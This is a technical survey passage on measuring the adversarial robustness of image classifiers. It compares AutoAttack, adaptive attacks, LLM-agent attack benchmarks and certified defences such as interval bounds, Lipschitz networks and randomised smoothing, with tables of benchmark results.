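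DLR = −(correct logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

If the logits are 10, 7 and 2 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −3/8, and multiplying all three logits by 1,000 doesn't change it. On 43 networks, attacks using the Carlini–Wagner loss overestimated robust accuracy by up to 21 points compared with attacks using DLR, and their estimates were never more than 5 points lower.

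### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly after all four attacks. Two of the four use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed perturbation range, and checks its progress at set points during its 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

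The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, that Croce and Hein measured with each attack. The budget is about 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
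| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

APGD with cross-entropy takes the least compute of the four attacks and is the most likely to overestimate robustness. It is most useful against randomised defences. Croce and Hein tested nine networks with such defences, and it gave the lowest robust accuracy of any single attack on each of them.

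APGD with the targeted DLR loss is effective against networks whose large logits hide the cross-entropy gradient. It reduced the Pang defence's robust accuracy to 0%, compared with 89.5% under the cross-entropy version. It also targets the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, which helps when the easiest class to reach is not the one the gradient initially favours. On another defence, targeting specific classes lowered the measured robust accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%. This was the most reliable of the four attacks, staying within 12 points of the best one on every network.

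FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. It treats the boundary between the correct class and another class as locally flat, steps towards it and tries to stay close to the original image. It uses the logits, so it still works when confidence is saturated. On the Wang and Zhang network, it reduced accuracy more than either form of APGD, and accuracy under the combined attacks was lower still, so different attacks must have succeeded on different images. FAB is a poor choice for testing randomised defences because it stops so close to the boundary that the next random draw may return the image to the correct class.

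Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, up to 5,000 times, and keeps those that reduce the network's lead for the correct class. It usually does worse than the other attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, by 9 points in the table's first row. But it can still succeed when a defence has made the gradients useless. It did best on the table's two hardest cases for gradients, the Xiao network and the MNIST one. On the Xiao network it reduced accuracy to 20.4%, while FAB found no adversarial examples.

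These results show that using the same attack on a defence and its baseline does not guarantee a fair comparison. Under APGD with cross-entropy, the Pang defence scores 89.5% and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scores 44.8%, so the defence looks twice as robust. Under all four attacks, the defence scores 0% and the baseline 44.0%. APGD with cross-entropy alone therefore overestimated the defence's robustness by 89.5 points, but was nearly accurate for the baseline.

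Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence, and do not present it as the strongest attack possible.

### Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations

PGD, APGD and Square try to maximise the loss while keeping the perturbation within a fixed size limit, so their results show only whether they succeed at that limit. FAB, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction.

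One run of a smallest-perturbation attack gives robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose it needs changes of 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 steps out of 255 to fool a network on five images. Robust accuracy is then 80% at 4/255 and 40% at 8/255. A fixed-budget attack has to run again for each budget, or search for the smallest budget that fools the network on each image, but it can use all its computation on the one budget of interest. On most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, targeted APGD gave slightly lower robust accuracy than FAB at 8/255.

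This advantage may come from FAB in particular. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) selects combinations of smallest-perturbation attacks from a large pool, within a query limit. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, these combinations matched or beat AutoAttack against most defences.

The same paper objects to ranking defences at a single, arbitrary budget. It instead takes the highest robustness that any network in a set achieves at each perturbation size, and ranks each defence by its distance from that curve. This would more fully describe defences like MMA, which was less robust than TRADES at 8/255 but slightly more robust at 16/255. However, the ranking depends on the set of networks, so adding one strong baseline can change every defence's result.

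### Adaptive attacks

Researchers tuned the standard attacks against existing defences, so a new defence can make those attacks fail by accident. An adaptive attacker studies the specific defence, works out why a standard attack might fail on it and removes the cause, which is often randomness or a component with unhelpful gradients.

If a defence adds fresh noise to the image each time it runs, its gradient also changes, and any single gradient may reflect mostly the noise. The attacker can compute many gradients at the same point and follow their average, a technique called expectation over transformation. Averaging 20 independent gradients, as Croce and Hein did, reduces the random part by a factor of about 4.5. Carlini and colleagues recommend first fixing the random choice and attacking that version. If that attack also fails, it probably contains a mistake, since the randomness has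 been removed.

Other defences contain a step, such as rounding or image compression, whose gradient is zero or undefined. The attacker can run the real step when computing the network's output but substitute a smooth function when computing the gradient. If the step returns something close to its input, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

The choice of substitute needs some care. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) compared three. Against a defence that converts pixel values into coarse codes, treating the conversion as if it did nothing left 18.5% robust accuracy, while replacing it with a small trained network left 3.7%. Against a defence based on JPEG compression, the order was reversed, with 9.6% for treating the step as if it did nothing and 14.9% for the trained network.

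The attacker can also replace the component that hinders the attack, build adversarial examples for the simplified network, and test them on the full defence. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, did this with a defence that combines predictions from several layers by an unusual ranking rule. AutoAttack had left it with 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 500 steps of ordinary PGD left 54.0%. Replacing the rule with a plain average while building the attack lowered this to 32.6%, and averaging gradients over the defence's randomness lowered it to 27.5%. More steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

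An attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is, if the perturbations exceed the permitted size. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' report had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the limit, so its figures were not valid bounds. The team now saves the finished adversarial images and checks them with a separate program, which would have caught the error.

### Automating the search

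Designing adaptive attacks takes expert time, and the same choices recur from one defence to the next. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a program, A3, that searches through combinations of known attacks, settings, losses and substitutes for parts of the network. It first decides which layers to remove or approximate. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each one for the images on which the earlier attacks failed. To save time, it tries 64 candidates on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats.

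Yao and colleagues ran A3 on 24 defended networks. On ten of them, it lowered robust accuracy 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. On five strong adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the two attacks' results differed by less than 0.1 point.

AutoAttack seems to measure the robustness of adversarially trained networks quite accurately, but it may greatly overestimate that of defences that work in other ways. If a paper proposes such a defence and uses only AutoAttack to compare it with an adversarially trained baseline, the comparison will therefore tend to favour the new defence. The evidence for AutoAttack's accuracy on adversarially trained networks is weaker than it looks, because every attack that A3 found for the five such networks was a variation on APGD. A new kind of attack might still lower their scores.

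Measured robustness also depends on how long an attack is allowed to search. AutoAttack left one defence with 64.9% robust accuracy. A3 gave a similar result, 63.6%, under the usual limit of at most three seconds per image for each attack, but 17.7% when the limit was 30 seconds.

More recent work uses language-model agents, which can read a defence's code and write a new attack. The preprint of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. A defence counts as broken if the agent reduces its robust accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

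The best agent on the real code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. Much of the difficulty was programming. The agent got 31 defences to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22 and made a one-step attack work on 13. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

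In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a group of agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real defences. These models date from 2025, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

A defence may survive such an agent because its code is awkward to work with rather than because it is robust. A successful attack is also limited evidence against the original defence, since the benchmark may include some defences in simplified form or with poor settings.

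### Checking the attack

Several checks can expose a weak attack without anyone having to invent a stronger one. Carlini and colleagues recommend these among others:

- With an unlimited budget, the attack should drive accuracy to zero, since it could simply replace the image with one from another class.
- Doubling the number of steps should not lower accuracy further. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, gradient attacks usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but gradient-free attacks may need more than 100,000.
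- Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient attacks, either on average or on more than a few individual images. The Xiao network in the table fails this check.
- A larger budget should never raise accuracy, and many steps should never do worse than one.

The baseline can also help check whether a direct attack on the defence is strong enough. Adversarial examples built for an undefended or adversarially trained network often transfer to a defended one. If they succeed more often than the direct attack, the direct attack is too weak.

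Zimmermann and colleagues devised a test of whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the evaluator keeps most of the defended network but retrains its last layer so that every test input has a differently classified input within the budget. The evaluator then runs the original attack on this altered network. If the attack finds no adversarial example for an input, it has missed one. When Zhang and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluation of the ensemble defence, the attack passed only 60% of the time.

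This test is more informative than running the same attack on an undefended network, because the altered network keeps the parts of the defence that might make the attack fail. The test does not detect problems in the last layer, because it replaces that layer, which is a serious gap for defences that change the output layer.

Passing a check for gradient masking is weaker evidence than failing one. In the ensemble defence's original evaluation, an attack with no limit on the perturbation turned a blank image into recognisable pictures of the target class. This suggested that the gradients were useful, but the defence was masking them at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

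*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that a quick automated screening step was right about gradient masking in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the step missed, which matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a high robustness score.

### How many test images?

Even with a perfect attack, an estimate of robust accuracy is uncertain if it comes from too few images. If a network's robust accuracy is p and the test uses n randomly chosen images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives this error at 50% robust accuracy, where it is largest. It also gives the standard error of the difference in robust accuracy between two such networks tested on separate sets of images.

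| Images | One network | Difference between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |

The true value lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time. A result of 50% on 100 images is therefore consistent with a true value anywhere from about 40% to 60%. A sample of 100 images is enough to show that a defence has collapsed, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, which found a fall of about 50 points with that many, but it is far too small to show that a defence beats its baseline by two points.

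Testing both networks on the same images usually helps, because many images are easy for both or hard for both and so tell us nothing about the difference. Only the images on which the networks disagree count. Suppose that on 1,000 images a defence is robust on 520 and its baseline on 500, and that they disagree on 100 images, 60 in favour of the defence and 40 in favour of the baseline. The gap is 2 points and its standard error is

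√(0.10 − 0.02²) / √1,000 ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 point.

When both networks are tested on the same images, the gap is two standard errors, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence. With separate sets of images, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the same gap would mean very little. Sharing images helps less as the networks disagree on more of them. If they disagreed on 400 images, the standard error would be 2.0 points. Papers should therefore report how many images each network gets right that the other gets wrong, which requires no further attacks.

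These calculations account only for variation from the choice of images. Retraining the same network from a different random start can also change its score, and testing more images does not correct for a weak attack. The misleading 89.5% for the Pang defence came from all 10,000 test images and had a standard error of only 0.3 points.

### An audit with mislabelled training images

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so it may hide places where a network is especially weak. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, try to create such places. A canary in their method is a training image with a deliberately false label.

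They first train a reference network on the correct labels. For each training image x, they compute the gap m(x) between the logit of the correct class and that of the runner-up, and estimate how small an attack could make it:

m(x) − ε × (sum of the absolute values of the components of ∇m(x)).

They take the 500 CIFAR-10 training images (1%) with the lowest values and relabel each one as its runner-up class. They then train the defended network from scratch on data that includes these mislabelled images, called canaries. For each canary whose false label the network has learned, they run 20 steps of PGD within 8/255 to try to make the network predict the correct label. They call a success a recovery.

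An adversarially trained ResNet-18 learned 337 of the canaries' false labels (67.4%), and the attack recovered 91.10% of these canaries. An ordinary attack on the same network succeeded on 36.82% of the test images that the network classified correctly. A small change, of at most 4/255, was enough to recover 61% of the learned canaries. Jung and Szyller conclude that the canaries reveal failures that standard evaluation largely misses.

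The two percentages are not directly comparable, though, because a recovery attack is probably much easier than an ordinary one. An ordinary attack on a picture of a cat has to overcome an answer that thousands of other cat pictures support. A recovery attack on a cat labelled "dog" pushes the network towards that answer and away from one it learned from a false label. It is also not obviously a fault if an attack can easily undo a false label.

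The canaries were also chosen for being close to the boundary, but this seems to explain less of the gap. When Jung and Szyller picked images at random and relabelled them as their runner-up class, the recovery rate was still 85.07%. But the network learned only 67 of these 500 labels, and those images may already have looked ambiguous, so random selection does not completely remove the effect of closeness. A cleaner comparison would attack the original 500 images, with their correct labels, in a network trained without canaries.

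The audit is also hard to use for comparing defences. The recovery rate was 88.59% for MART, a variant of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified images, and 64.29% for TRADES, although ordinary attack success was similar for both. The network trained with TRADES had learned 98.0% of the false labels, compared with 80.6% for MART, so its lower recovery rate may mean only that it memorised them more firmly. The two networks also had different training schedules. For plain adversarial training, raising the share of canaries from 1% to 2% lowered the recovery rate from 91.10% to 75.59%. All the experiments used one fixed random seed, so it is unclear how much of these differences is due to chance.

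The audit is easier to interpret for certified defences, which come with a proof that an image's label cannot change within a certain distance, called its certified radius. Jung and Szyller tested randomised smoothing and CROWN-IBP, a method that trains a network while computing guaranteed limits on its outputs. With 1% canaries, recovery was 26.92% for smoothing and 31.71% for CROWN-IBP, while ordinary attacks succeeded 8.25% and 15.25% of the time, respectively.

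The canaries had much smaller certified radii than ordinary images. For smoothing, the average l2 radius was 0.061 for canaries and 0.449 for ordinary images. For CROWN-IBP, the average l-infinity radius was 0.009 for canaries and 0.046 for ordinary images. About 4.6% of the canaries had a CROWN-IBP radius of zero, which means no guarantee. None of the recoveries took place inside a certified radius. A recovery there would have revealed an error in the proof or the code.

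## Evidence from proofs: how certified robustness is measured

Unlike an attack, a proof of robustness covers every perturbation within the budget, including those nobody has tried. Certified accuracy counts the test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. For one network, one norm and one budget,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

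Certified accuracy can be lower than true robust accuracy because a method of proof can fail on an input that is in fact robust, and accuracy under attack can be higher because an attack can miss. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of networks trained to be easy to certify, reports both figures for each network. One of its CIFAR-10 networks has 64.41% certified accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 2/255 and 67.69% accuracy under attack. The network's true robust accuracy lies between the two, and the gap consists of 328 test images on which neither the proof nor the attack succeeded.

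### Exact verification

At (0.5, 0.5), the small classifier from the first section has a score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 of 2.5. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.3 can lower the score by at most 0.3 × (3 + 4) = 2.1. The score therefore stays at or above 0.4, which proves that the classifier answers A everywhere within the budget.

A ReLU network would be just as easy if we knew which of its units were on. Some units stay on, or stay off, for every input within the budget. The others are unstable, and k unstable units allow up to 2^k combinations, each with its own linear formula. An exact verifier searches these combinations by branch and bound, fixing one unit at a time as on or off and dropping a branch as soon as a quickly computed bound rules out a counterexample there. Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns a counterexample whenever the network is not robust. Exact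 verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of units.

In practice, researchers set a time limit and count an image as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, allowed 1,000 seconds per image. Verifying the networks from one training method took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours, and the same configurations still ranked highest.

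These verifiers usually fail on ordinary adversarially trained networks. Mao and colleagues trained some with PGD and could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, so they list the certified accuracy as roughly zero. Ten images is a very small sample, since a verifier that could certify 20% of all images would still fail on ten in a row about one time in ten. More importantly, the result is weak evidence about where the boundary is, because those networks kept 72.41% accuracy under attack at 2/255.

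### Interval bounds and linear relaxations

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes much less computation. It replaces every number in the network with an interval that contains all the values it could take. In the small classifier with a budget of 0.3, both inputs lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so 3x₁ lies between 0.6 and 2.4, 4x₂ lies between 0.8 and 3.2, and the score lies between 0.4 and 4.6. The lower bound of 0.4 is the true minimum score.

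With more layers the intervals become too wide. Consider a network with two identical hidden units that computes

relu(x) − relu(x) + 0.1

for x between −1 and 1. The output is always 0.1, so its sign never changes and the network is perfectly robust. But IBP gives each unit the interval from 0 to 1, their difference the interval from −1 to 1, and the output the interval from −0.9 to 1.1. This includes negative numbers, so certification fails. An output of −0.9 would need the first unit to be 0 while the second is 1, which is impossible because both have the same input, but the intervals keep no record of that.

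Linear relaxations such as CROWN keep part of the record. They enclose each unstable unit between two straight lines that depend on its input. Here relu(x) is at least x/2 and at most (x + 1)/2, so the output is at least

x/2 − (x + 1)/2 + 0.1 = −0.4.

This bound is better than −0.9 but still too low for a proof. A less suitable lower line, such as zero, gives −0.9 again, so some verifiers search for good lines. Branch and bound completes the proof by splitting at x = 0. Both units output 0 when x is below zero and x when it is above, so the result is 0.1 in either case.

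Now suppose a defence deletes the two units and outputs 0.1. The function is the same, so no boundary has moved, but IBP now certifies every input. Certified accuracy can therefore rise just because the network has become easier to analyse, as accuracy under attack can rise just because the network has become harder to attack. Anyone who claims that a defence moved the boundary should use the same verifier and time limit on the baseline, and report accuracy under attack for both networks.

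### Lipschitz margins

A third kind of certificate limits how fast the scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the vector of scores by more than L × d. In the small classifier L is 5 under the l2 norm, and dividing the score by L gives the exact distance to the boundary. With several classes, Brau and colleagues give the certified l2 radius as

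(largest logit − second-largest logit) / (√2 × L).

The √2 accounts for the two logits moving towards each other at the same time. Computing this takes one forward pass through the network if L is known.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the separate layers can give far too high an estimate for the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the certified radius is only a quarter of what it could be. Designers avoid this by building every layer from orthogonal matrices, which preserve length, or from close approximations to them. Brau and colleagues compare a network of this type with an ordinary ResNet-56 on one CIFAR-10 picture. The ResNet's logit gap of 10.2 vanished within an l2 distance of about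 0.07, while the Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24.

The estimate of L must never be too low, because an underestimate inflates the radius. The power method, a common way to compute L, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early is unsafe. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues formally checked a certifier's published code and found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a budget of 1.58, although many had adversarial examples within that distance. If certified accuracy is higher than accuracy under attack at the same norm and budget, one of the two figures is wrong.

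### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for any classifier, however large. It turns a base classifier into a smoothed one, which assigns an input x the class that the base classifier returns most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every number in x.

Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns the winning class for a noisy copy of x. Suppose first that the classifier's boundary is flat and lies a distance d from x. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, so p = Φ(d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for d gives d = σΦ⁻¹(p).

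Real boundaries are not flat, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that a flat boundary is the worst case for a given p. Brau and colleagues give the reason in Lipschitz terms: however irregular the base classifier is, moving x by an l2 distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ. The class keeps its majority as long as p is above one half, which means as long as Φ⁻¹(p) is positive. The smoothed answer therefore cannot change within the radius

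R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 0.58.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the procedure counts votes and uses a lower confidence bound. In their canary audit, Jung and Szyller picked the class with 100 noisy copies, then estimated its share of the vote with 10,000 new ones, at a confidence level of 99.9%. If 9,930 of the 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.99. Even if all of them agree, the bound is 0.9993, which caps the radius at 0.80 for σ = 0.25. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses 100,000 copies for CIFAR-10, which raises the cap to 0.95. Two smoothed classifiers are therefore comparable only if they are certified with the same number of noisy copies.

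The 99.9% confidence level applies to each image separately, so a test of 10,000 images could produce up to about ten false certificates on average. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still have adversarial examples very close to the image, and finding them does not contradict the proof. To get an upper bound on robust accuracy, an evaluator has to attack the smoothed classifier itself, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recommends. That paper found accuracy under PGD well above the certified accuracy. It attributes part of the gap to the proof, which allows for base classifiers much less smooth than real ones. A radius that takes smoothness into account came closer to the attack result, but it is not guaranteed, because it relies on an estimated Lipschitz constant.

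More noise allows larger radii but makes pictures harder to recognise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this on CIFAR-10 using a system that removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and then classifies the result. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at several l2 radii. The last row shows their own method, which chooses a noise level for each image.

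| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Chosen per image | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

The new method beat an earlier one of the same kind at most radii, and it is the only entry in the table with a respectable score at every radius. But the best fixed noise level did better at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, even though Sun and colleagues had fine-tuned only their own classifier. Someone who cares about a single radius should compare a new smoothing method with the best fixed noise level for that radius.

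### Baselines for a certified defence

For a defence with l-infinity certificates, the natural baseline is a network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP). Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point an attack has found, but a worse point may exist. IBP training lowers the loss for the worst output within the computed intervals, which is always at least as high as the true worst-case loss. However, it constrains the network heavily and makes clean accuracy much lower.

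Later methods loosen the constraint. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and linear relaxations for the last step. SABR finds an adversarial example and propagates intervals only through a small box around it. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the PGD loss and the IBP loss. The SABR and MTL-IBP losses no longer bound the worst case, but this does not weaken the certificates, because the verifier checks the finished network regardless of how it was trained.

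Mao and colleagues retrained all of these with the same architecture, better-tuned settings and one verifier. Earlier papers had mostly copied the scores of competing methods from other papers, which had used different verifiers and time limits. Some of the published code also had mistakes in batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values using averages over a batch of images.

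Older methods improved a good deal, and the newer methods' lead shrank. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the best method's advantage over IBP in certified accuracy fell from 0.52 points to 0.15. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.47 points to 0.13 at 8/255 and from 10.4 to 8.4 at 2/255. The advantage at 2/255 was still large, so the newer methods had made real progress there.

Every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but most papers report one setting per method. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 automated trials per method on each task to map this trade-off. The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

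| Method | Earlier papers | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |

In the earlier papers, MTL-IBP beat CROWN-IBP by 9.3 points of certified accuracy. After two rounds of tuning, the gap is 3.6 points. A new method that beat the published CROWN-IBP score by five points would have looked like a clear advance, but it would score lower than CROWN-IBP with better settings.

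The last column is somewhat too high for every method. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test set, as is usual in the field, so that their figures would be comparable with earlier ones. When they chose settings on a held-out fifth of the training pictures instead, the results at 2/255 were worse for all four methods. Holding out those pictures may also have left less data for training, in which case the original figures are inflated by less than the full drop.

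Smoothing needs two baselines. One is a base classifier trained on images with plain Gaussian noise, which shows what smoothing achieves alone. The other is the 2019 method of Salman and colleagues, which trains the base classifier on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that this method still had the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radii below 0.5, while methods that remove the noise before classifying did better at larger radii. If a paper compares its method only with plain noise training, the gain it reports may be one that Salman and colleagues had already achieved.

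The size of the test set matters here too, because smoothing is slow. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per image for 10,000 votes with ordinary smoothing. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports gains of 5.6 and 6.1 points over the previous best method at radii of 0.25 and 0.5. Its method requires at least 100 million network evaluations per image, and the paper tests it on 512 images. If the earlier method's score came from a different set of that size, the standard error of the difference could be as much as 3.1 points, so the gains are likely but not certain.

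For Lipschitz-bounded networks, differences in size and training data can easily hide the effect of the design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255, compared with 78.3% for BRONet, the strongest earlier design. But the LipNeXt network had 512 million parameters and BRONet had 68 million. At about equal size and without generated training images, LipNeXt scored 71.2% and BRONet 70.6%. LipNeXt's advantage was greater at larger radii (3.4 points at 108/255), so the design probably does help. Generated images helped more, raising BRONet's score at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%.

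### An adversarially trained network as the baseline

A certified defence should also be compared with an ordinary adversarially trained network under attack, to show how much robustness and clean accuracy is lost in exchange for the proof. Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results allow this comparison on a single architecture. EDAC is a more recent form of adversarial training, and all figures are in per cent.

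| Budget | Training | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.7 | about 0 | 72.4 |
| 2/255 | EDAC | 89.2 | about 0 | 72.4 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 67.7 |
| 8/255 | PGD | 78.7 | about 0 | 35.9 |
| 8/255 | EDAC | 79.0 | about 0 | 42.5 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 | 35.3 | 35.5 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.7 | 35.3 | 36.1 |

For the IBP networks the bracket is only 0.1 or 0.2 points wide, so we know their true robust accuracy almost exactly. This fits a theoretical result in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) that IBP training can end in a state where the interval bounds closely match the true robustness. The bracket is narrow partly because certified training leaves fewer unstable units. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many with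 IBP as with EDAC. Having fewer unstable units shortens the verifier's search and makes the loss smoother, which helps attacks find the adversarial examples that exist.

At 8/255, SABR scored 36.1% under attack and PGD training scored 35.9%. This small lead is weak evidence that certified training is a good way to get empirical robustness, because SABR's clean accuracy was 26 points lower and EDAC did much better than either under attack. The PGD baseline is also low by general standards, because all these networks share a small architecture that suits verifiers. Plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 reaches about 47% under attack.

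*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) proposes using certified-training methods, tuned for accuracy under attack, to tighten a network's intervals. Adversarial training with many attack steps takes longer than training with one but gives better robustness. The paper reports that the IBP loss also falls as the number of steps rises, so the more robust networks have tighter intervals. This doesn't show that tighter intervals cause the robustness, since both could result from a network that is closer to linear around each image. A fair test needs a multi-step baseline with the same architecture and similar compute. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) does the reverse, using adversarially trained networks as teachers for certified ones.

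### Current certified scores

The table gives some of the highest certified accuracies in recent papers, in per cent.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion model, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 |
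| ImageNet | l2, 36/255 (0.14) | LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | l2, 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet | l2, 1.0 | Smoothing with a diffusion model, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 52.4 |

On CIFAR-10 at the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reached 41.78% certified accuracy using generated training images. IBP-type methods have stayed near 35% at this budget, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports that Lipschitz-based networks achieve the best results.

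At 8/255, the budget most papers use, the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack, 32 points above the certified record. The gap is much smaller at 2/255, where certified accuracy reaches 64.5% and EDAC, an adversarially trained network, keeps 72.4% under attack. This is partly because the EDAC network is small.

ImageNet has no such direct comparison, since researchers usually attack ImageNet classifiers at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by that much produces a perturbation with an l2 length of about 6.1, far outside a certified radius of 1. In the two ImageNet rows at radius 1, smoothing is 30 points ahead, but its guarantee is probabilistic, each answer takes thousands of runs of the network, and the system relies on large pretrained models.

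### Why one column cannot rank them

The adversarially trained network's 73.71% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while the certified network's 41.78% is a lower bound. Sorting defences by their best robustness figures would put the adversarially trained network first. That order may well be right, but these two figures don't prove it, because the true values could lie in either order.

These measurements prove that one network is more robust than another on a set of test images only if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack, at the same norm and budget and on the same images. Mao and colleagues report one such case. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, a network trained with TAPS, another mixture of IBP and PGD, has 93.95% certified accuracy, and a PGD-trained network has 93.83% accuracy under attack. The TAPS network leads by only 12 images in 10,000, and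 it loses that lead when the baseline is EDAC, which has 95.02% accuracy under attack.

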